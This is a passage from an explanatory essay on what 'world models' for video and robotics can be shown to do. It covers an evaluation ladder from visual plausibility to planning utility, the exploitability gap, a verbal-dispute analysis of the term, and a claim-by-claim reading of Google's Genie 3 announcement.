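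This suggests that text-to-video generators are more useful than most of the earlier definitions imply, since a robot can act on their videos. But such a system never compares two actions. It generates a video of one good outcome, which the robot then tries to reproduce. If the video shows the cup sliding 10 cm when a full cup can slide only 3 cm, the error isn't detected until the robot pushes the cup.

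A single network that has learned the joint probability could in principle make the comparison if the actions are fixed and it predicts only the frames. But the instruction can distort that prediction. Once the robot's commands are fixed, the instruction shouldn't affect where the cup stops, unless it contains information the camera can't show. In recordings by skilled operators, however, the instruction is a good clue to the outcome, as Dianjing's scores suggested. A network can lower its training error by using that clue, and will then predict that the cup reaches the mark whatever the commands are.

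Dreamer 4 solves this problem within a single network that predicts frames, actions, rewards and values, by giving the part that predicts frames no access to the task. Hafner and colleagues call this crucial because it means that only actions can directly influence the predicted future. An engineer can test a world action model without such a barrier by keeping the commands the same and changing the instruction from "push the cup to the mark" to "push the cup off the table". If the cup now falls in the video, the model has predicted the instruction's usual result instead of the result of the commands.

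## What evidence each claim requires

To test whether a model predicts what a robot's commands cause, researchers can keep the commands the same and change the robot's instruction. Asking people whether a video looks real doesn't test this. Researchers offer both kinds of result as evidence about "world models", which makes the difference easy to miss.

Yu and colleagues find six claims behind the name:

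- The model predicts plausible future video.
- It can estimate or rank how well policies perform.
- Policies get better in the real environment after a planner or training program has used it.
- It helps to choose, or to recover from video, actions that succeed in reality.
- Its output is useful training data for another system.
- Its internal state preserves enough of the task's structure for prediction and control.

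Evidence for one of these claims is not automatically evidence for another. Yu and colleagues use the term *claim/evidence mismatch* for confusing the two, which can happen without dishonesty. For example, a team might measure picture quality because that is easy and put "world model" in the paper's title, and a robotics engineer might then take the title to mean that the model can be used to test policies.

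### From looking real to improving decisions

To separate the claims, Yu and colleagues arrange the existing tests on a ladder from L0 to L7.

| Level | Question | A typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| L0, visual plausibility | Does the output look like real video? | Human preference |
| L1, logged-future prediction | Does it match a recording that the model hasn't seen? | PSNR, the pixel-by-pixel agreement |
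| L2, semantic alignment | Does it show the right task, objects and scene? | A vision-language model's verdict |
| L3, physical plausibility | Does it obey everyday physics and geometry? | Questions such as whether objects pass through each other |
| L4, action controllability and interventional fidelity | Does changing the action change the outcome correctly? | Error in the path of the robot or an object |
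| L5, reward, value and outcome fidelity | Does the model predict success and failure accurately? | Share of predicted successes that are real |
| L6, policy evaluation and ranking | Do policies do as well in the model as in reality? | Correlation between predicted and real success rates |
| L7, policy optimization and planning utility | Does using the model improve decisions? | Gain in real success over a baseline policy |

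The first four levels assess the video itself. Yu and colleagues treat L4 as the threshold for a model meant to support decisions, because it is the first level at which a model that ignores actions must fail. L5 to L7 give the most direct evidence of usefulness.

GameNGen did well at L0, where raters could barely tell its clips from clips of the real Doom, and worse at L1, where its frames soon diverged from the recorded game. WorldEcho tests L4 for the robot's arms but not for the objects they handle. The Veo simulator's ranking of eight policies belongs at L6, and Dreamer 4's crafting of iron pickaxes belongs at L7.

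Yu and colleagues warn that the ladder is a simplification. The levels differ in several ways that are only partly related: whether a test examines the video or the decisions, whether it uses recorded or chosen actions, whether the model works from real history or its own output, and whether the policies are fixed or found by searching in the model. The levels therefore don't add up to a single score, and a model can do well at a high level without passing the lower ones. V-JEPA 2, for example, plans robot movements (L7) but produces no video to rate at L0.

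L7 is also the hardest level to interpret. A policy may improve after practice in a video model because of the reward program, the training method or the choice of data rather than the model itself, so Yu and colleagues want results from L4 to L6 as well.

Some of the earlier evidence has no level of its own on the ladder. According to Yu and colleagues, the test of whether a model treats equivalent taxi routes alike applies across levels. Kang's question of whether a model has learned a law that holds outside its training range also has no separate level, because L3 requires only that a video look physically possible.

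### What about forty papers measured

Yu and colleagues then recorded which levels the recent literature covers. They examined roughly forty works on training policies, testing them or supplying them with data, the works most likely to make claims about decisions. They counted a work as covering a level if it reported at least one numerical answer to that level's question.

L1 and L7 are the most common levels, and many papers report only these. Such papers show that the model can continue a recording and that a policy improved, but not whether the model correctly predicted the effects of actions, which would connect the two results.

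Only about a dozen works test whether the model ranks policies correctly (L6), and nearly all of these are specifically about evaluating policies. Essentially none measures what Yu and colleagues call the exploitability gap:

$$\text{XGap} = \hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is a policy that a training program or planner produced using the model, $\hat J$ is its average score in the model, and $J$ is its average score in reality. A large positive gap $\hat J - J$ means the search found behaviour that works only in the model.

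Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 Doom scores are enough to calculate this gap. The controller trained at the lowest temperature scored 1,893 steps higher in the model than in the real game. The one trained at 1.30 scored 21 steps lower in the model, so its two scores almost matched, but the controller trained at 1.15 did better in the real game. The gap measures how much the model overestimates a controller, so a developer who wants a good policy also has to look at the real score.

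The counts are approximate because Yu and colleagues took them from their own tables and did not audit every appendix. They also say that demonstrations without numbers don't count, but they list WorldGym at L4 with a test of control that its entry describes as qualitative. This listing slightly overstates the evidence in the literature, so it doesn't weaken the finding that important measurements are missing. Yu and colleagues also have a stake in the subject, since Yu co-authored at least three of the four works that they call the clearest exceptions.

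Cost explains part of the gap in the evidence, because repeated trials on real robots are so slow. Yu and colleagues suggest a minimum for such robots:

1. Try different actions from the same starting arrangement on a handful of tabletop tasks, and compare the effects with the model's predictions.
2. Run three to five policies of clearly different strength in the model and on the robot.
3. Carry out the plans that the model scores highest, and see whether they work.

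They admit that this is much weaker than a full test. The third step is still very useful for the effort it takes, because a few failures of highly rated plans would be enough to show that a search had exploited the model.

### Two models and two policies

Suppose a developer has two policies for putting cups on a shelf, one careful and one fast, and wants to know which is better without wearing out the robot. The developer runs each policy 100 times in two video models. One produces sharp video but, like a hypothetical model Yu and colleagues describe, shows a smooth grasp almost regardless of what the gripper does. The other blurs textures but usually gets contact right. The developer later checks the results against 100 real trials per policy.

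| | Sharp model | Rough model | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who take its clips for real | 48% | 15% | – |
| Physics score from an automatic judge, out of 5 | 4.8 | 3.6 | – |
| Success of the careful policy | 88% | 55% | 70% |
| Success of the fast policy | 91% | 30% | 40% |

A developer who trusted the sharp model would choose the fast policy and lose 30 percentage points. But with 100 runs each, the sharp model's three-point difference between the policies could easily be chance, so it doesn't show which policy is better. The rough model's 25-point difference is unlikely to be chance.

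These results support some statements and not others:

| Statement | Sharp model | Rough model |
|---|---|---|
| It generates realistic video | Supported | Contradicted |
| It ranked these two policies correctly | Contradicted | Supported |
| It predicts success rates to within five points | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| It will rank other policies correctly | Doubtful, given this failure | Weakly supported, by one pair |
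| Training inside it will produce a better policy | Not tested | Not tested |

The fourth row matters because a model with no information about the policies would still order a single pair correctly half the time. For the last row, suppose the developer trains a new policy inside the rough model, and it succeeds 85% of the time there but 50% on the robot. The exploitability gap is 35 points, and the new policy is 20 points worse than the careful policy the developer already had. The rough model was good enough for choosing between two finished policies but not for training a new one.

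An average over all the scores could still put the sharp model first, so Yu and colleagues prefer to report each level separately. If a leaderboard needs one number, they propose setting it to zero whenever a model fails a minimum standard for the effects of actions, for outcomes or for ranking, so that visual quality can't make up for the failure.

Yu and colleagues argue that only measurement can show how often video scores are misleading, in reply to the objection that a model for making decisions should obviously be judged by decisions. They cite WorldArena, where the models ranked differently by appearance than by usefulness. In a field where the two rankings agreed, picture quality would be a reasonable substitute for usefulness and much easier to measure.

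### The dispute without the term

The argument over who has built a world model may be only about words. William James gave the classic example of such an argument. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and the question is whether he has gone round the squirrel. He has been to the north, east, south and west of it, but never behind it. People who agree on all this can only be disagreeing about what "go round" means.

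The philosopher David Chalmers (2011), in *Verbal Disputes*, proposes a test for less obvious cases:

1. Ban the disputed term, along with any synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about, and whose answer would bring them to agree on the original question.
3. If there is such a sentence, at least part of the dispute is about facts. If there isn't, the dispute is verbal.

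The test can fail for very basic terms. If a language has only one moral word, banning it may leave speakers unable to state a real moral disagreement. "World model" is not that basic, because people can state their disagreement using words like "video", "action" and "predict".

With the term banned, the positions on models such as Genie 3 come apart like this:

| Position | What the others can accept | What somebody still disputes |
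|---|---|---|
| Parker-Holder and Fruchter: Genie 3 is a world model | It generates frames in real time in response to key presses | Robots can usefully train in what it generates |
| World Labs: it is a renderer | It outputs pixels, not geometry or dynamics | Its output is not reliable enough to train a robot |
| LeCun: video generators are not world models | They generate detail that nobody could have predicted | Learning to generate such detail is the wrong way to get predictions for planning |
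| Gu: a world model is the "model" in model-based reinforcement learning | An agent needs predictions that depend on its actions | Training on enough varied video will lead to them |

The entries in the middle column don't depend on which models may be called world models. The questions in the right-hand column remain even if the name is settled, and most concern whether a model that has learned mainly from video will correctly predict what happens when someone sets an action from outside. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, observes that the right response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over, but here that applies only to the dispute about the name.

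Chalmers adds that whether a dispute is verbal depends on who is having it. Zeng and colleagues count interactive video generators with long-term memory as world models, while the narrow reading also requires that actions have the correct effects. Defenders of these two definitions could agree on every test result for Genie 3 and still disagree about whether to call it a world model, and that dispute would be purely verbal. LeCun's dispute with Google is only partly verbal, because experiments could refute his reason for excluding video generators but not his definition.

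Collecting more video alone can't settle the factual question. As the traffic-jam example showed, even unlimited recordings can leave an action's effect undetermined when a hidden cause influences both the action and the outcome. Defenders of video training have to argue that such causes matter little in practice, or that a modest amount of varied action data corrects the errors. To test the second argument, researchers could train a pretrained video generator and an untrained copy on the same robot recordings, give both models randomly chosen commands, and compare where each model predicts the objects will end up with where they actually do. The lamp experiment made a similar comparison for swinging lamps, and the pretrained models extrapolated better.

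### A broad name or a reserved one

The verbal part of the dispute may still have consequences. Chalmers points out that words matter when they carry legal force or strong associations, as "torture" does. "World model" is much less charged, but it suggests to a buyer that the product can accurately predict what would happen.

People who would keep the broad name can point out that it is already in general use and that the same model often serves several purposes. Dreamer 4, for example, generates playable video and trains an agent. A common name also at least helps researchers find one another's results, and Zidan and colleagues describe groups working on latent dynamics, video prediction and planning with language as developing their methods in relative isolation. Qualifiers can make the name precise. Yu and colleagues offer a template for them, called a *decision contract*, which specifies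 the tasks, the kind of policy, the form of the actions, the length of the rollouts and the decision the model is meant to support. Choromanski's simulator would then be a world model for ranking Gemini Robotics policies on two-armed tabletop tasks, with actions given as commanded positions and rollouts lasting eight seconds.

Qualifiers get lost, as when a news report said Genie 3's one-minute memory lasted several minutes. A headline would shorten or drop a label as long as the one for Choromanski's simulator.

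Reserving the name "world model" for models that have passed a test of action effects would protect readers who see only the headline from being misled. It would also keep the term close to its older use in reinforcement learning. Developers of other systems could call them interactive video generators, which is accurate and neutral. But a reserved name would need qualifiers too, since a model can pass the test for one task and fail it for another. Developers also need a name for a model before anyone has tested it.

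Both proposals need the qualifiers, so insisting on them seems more useful than arguing over the term "world model". For questions of the form "What is X?", Chalmers similarly advises asking what role X should play and then finding out what can play it.

### Reading the Genie 3 announcement

A reader can apply this to a company's announcement by replacing the name with what the model is supposed to do, then looking for a measurement that supports each claim. The table does this for Parker-Holder and Fruchter's announcement of Genie 3.

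| Claim | Evidence in the text | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Users can move through generated scenes in real time | 24 frames a second, with recordings | The claim itself |
| Scenes stay consistent | "A few minutes", memory of up to one minute, an example with trees | Some permanence of objects (L3), with no error rate |
| World models let agents predict the effects of their actions | No comparison with a known outcome | No evidence at L4 |
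| Agents can pursue goals in the generated worlds | Recordings of the SIMA agent, no success rate | An agent can operate the controls |
| Genie 3 can help evaluate agents and find their weaknesses | No comparison with results elsewhere | No evidence at L6 |
| It can provide a space to train robots | No agent trained there and tested elsewhere | No evidence at L7 |

Parker-Holder and Fruchter accurately describe the SIMA experiment as a test of compatibility for *future* agent training. They also acknowledge that modelling interactions between several independent agents remains a research problem.

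The announcement therefore supports the claim that Genie 3 generates scenes that a person or an agent can move through in real time and that stay largely the same for a few minutes. That is enough to call it a world model in the broad sense. The stronger claims may still be true, and Google may have made some of the missing measurements privately, but the announcement gives a robotics company no basis for using Genie 3 to choose a policy.

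The same reading applies to Genie 4, which Google says can simulate aerodynamics and collisions, according to Gangwar. A demonstration video can show that a collision looks right, but to show that Genie 4 predicts collisions, Google would have to set up real ones, give the model the moment before impact, and measure how far its objects end up from the real objects.
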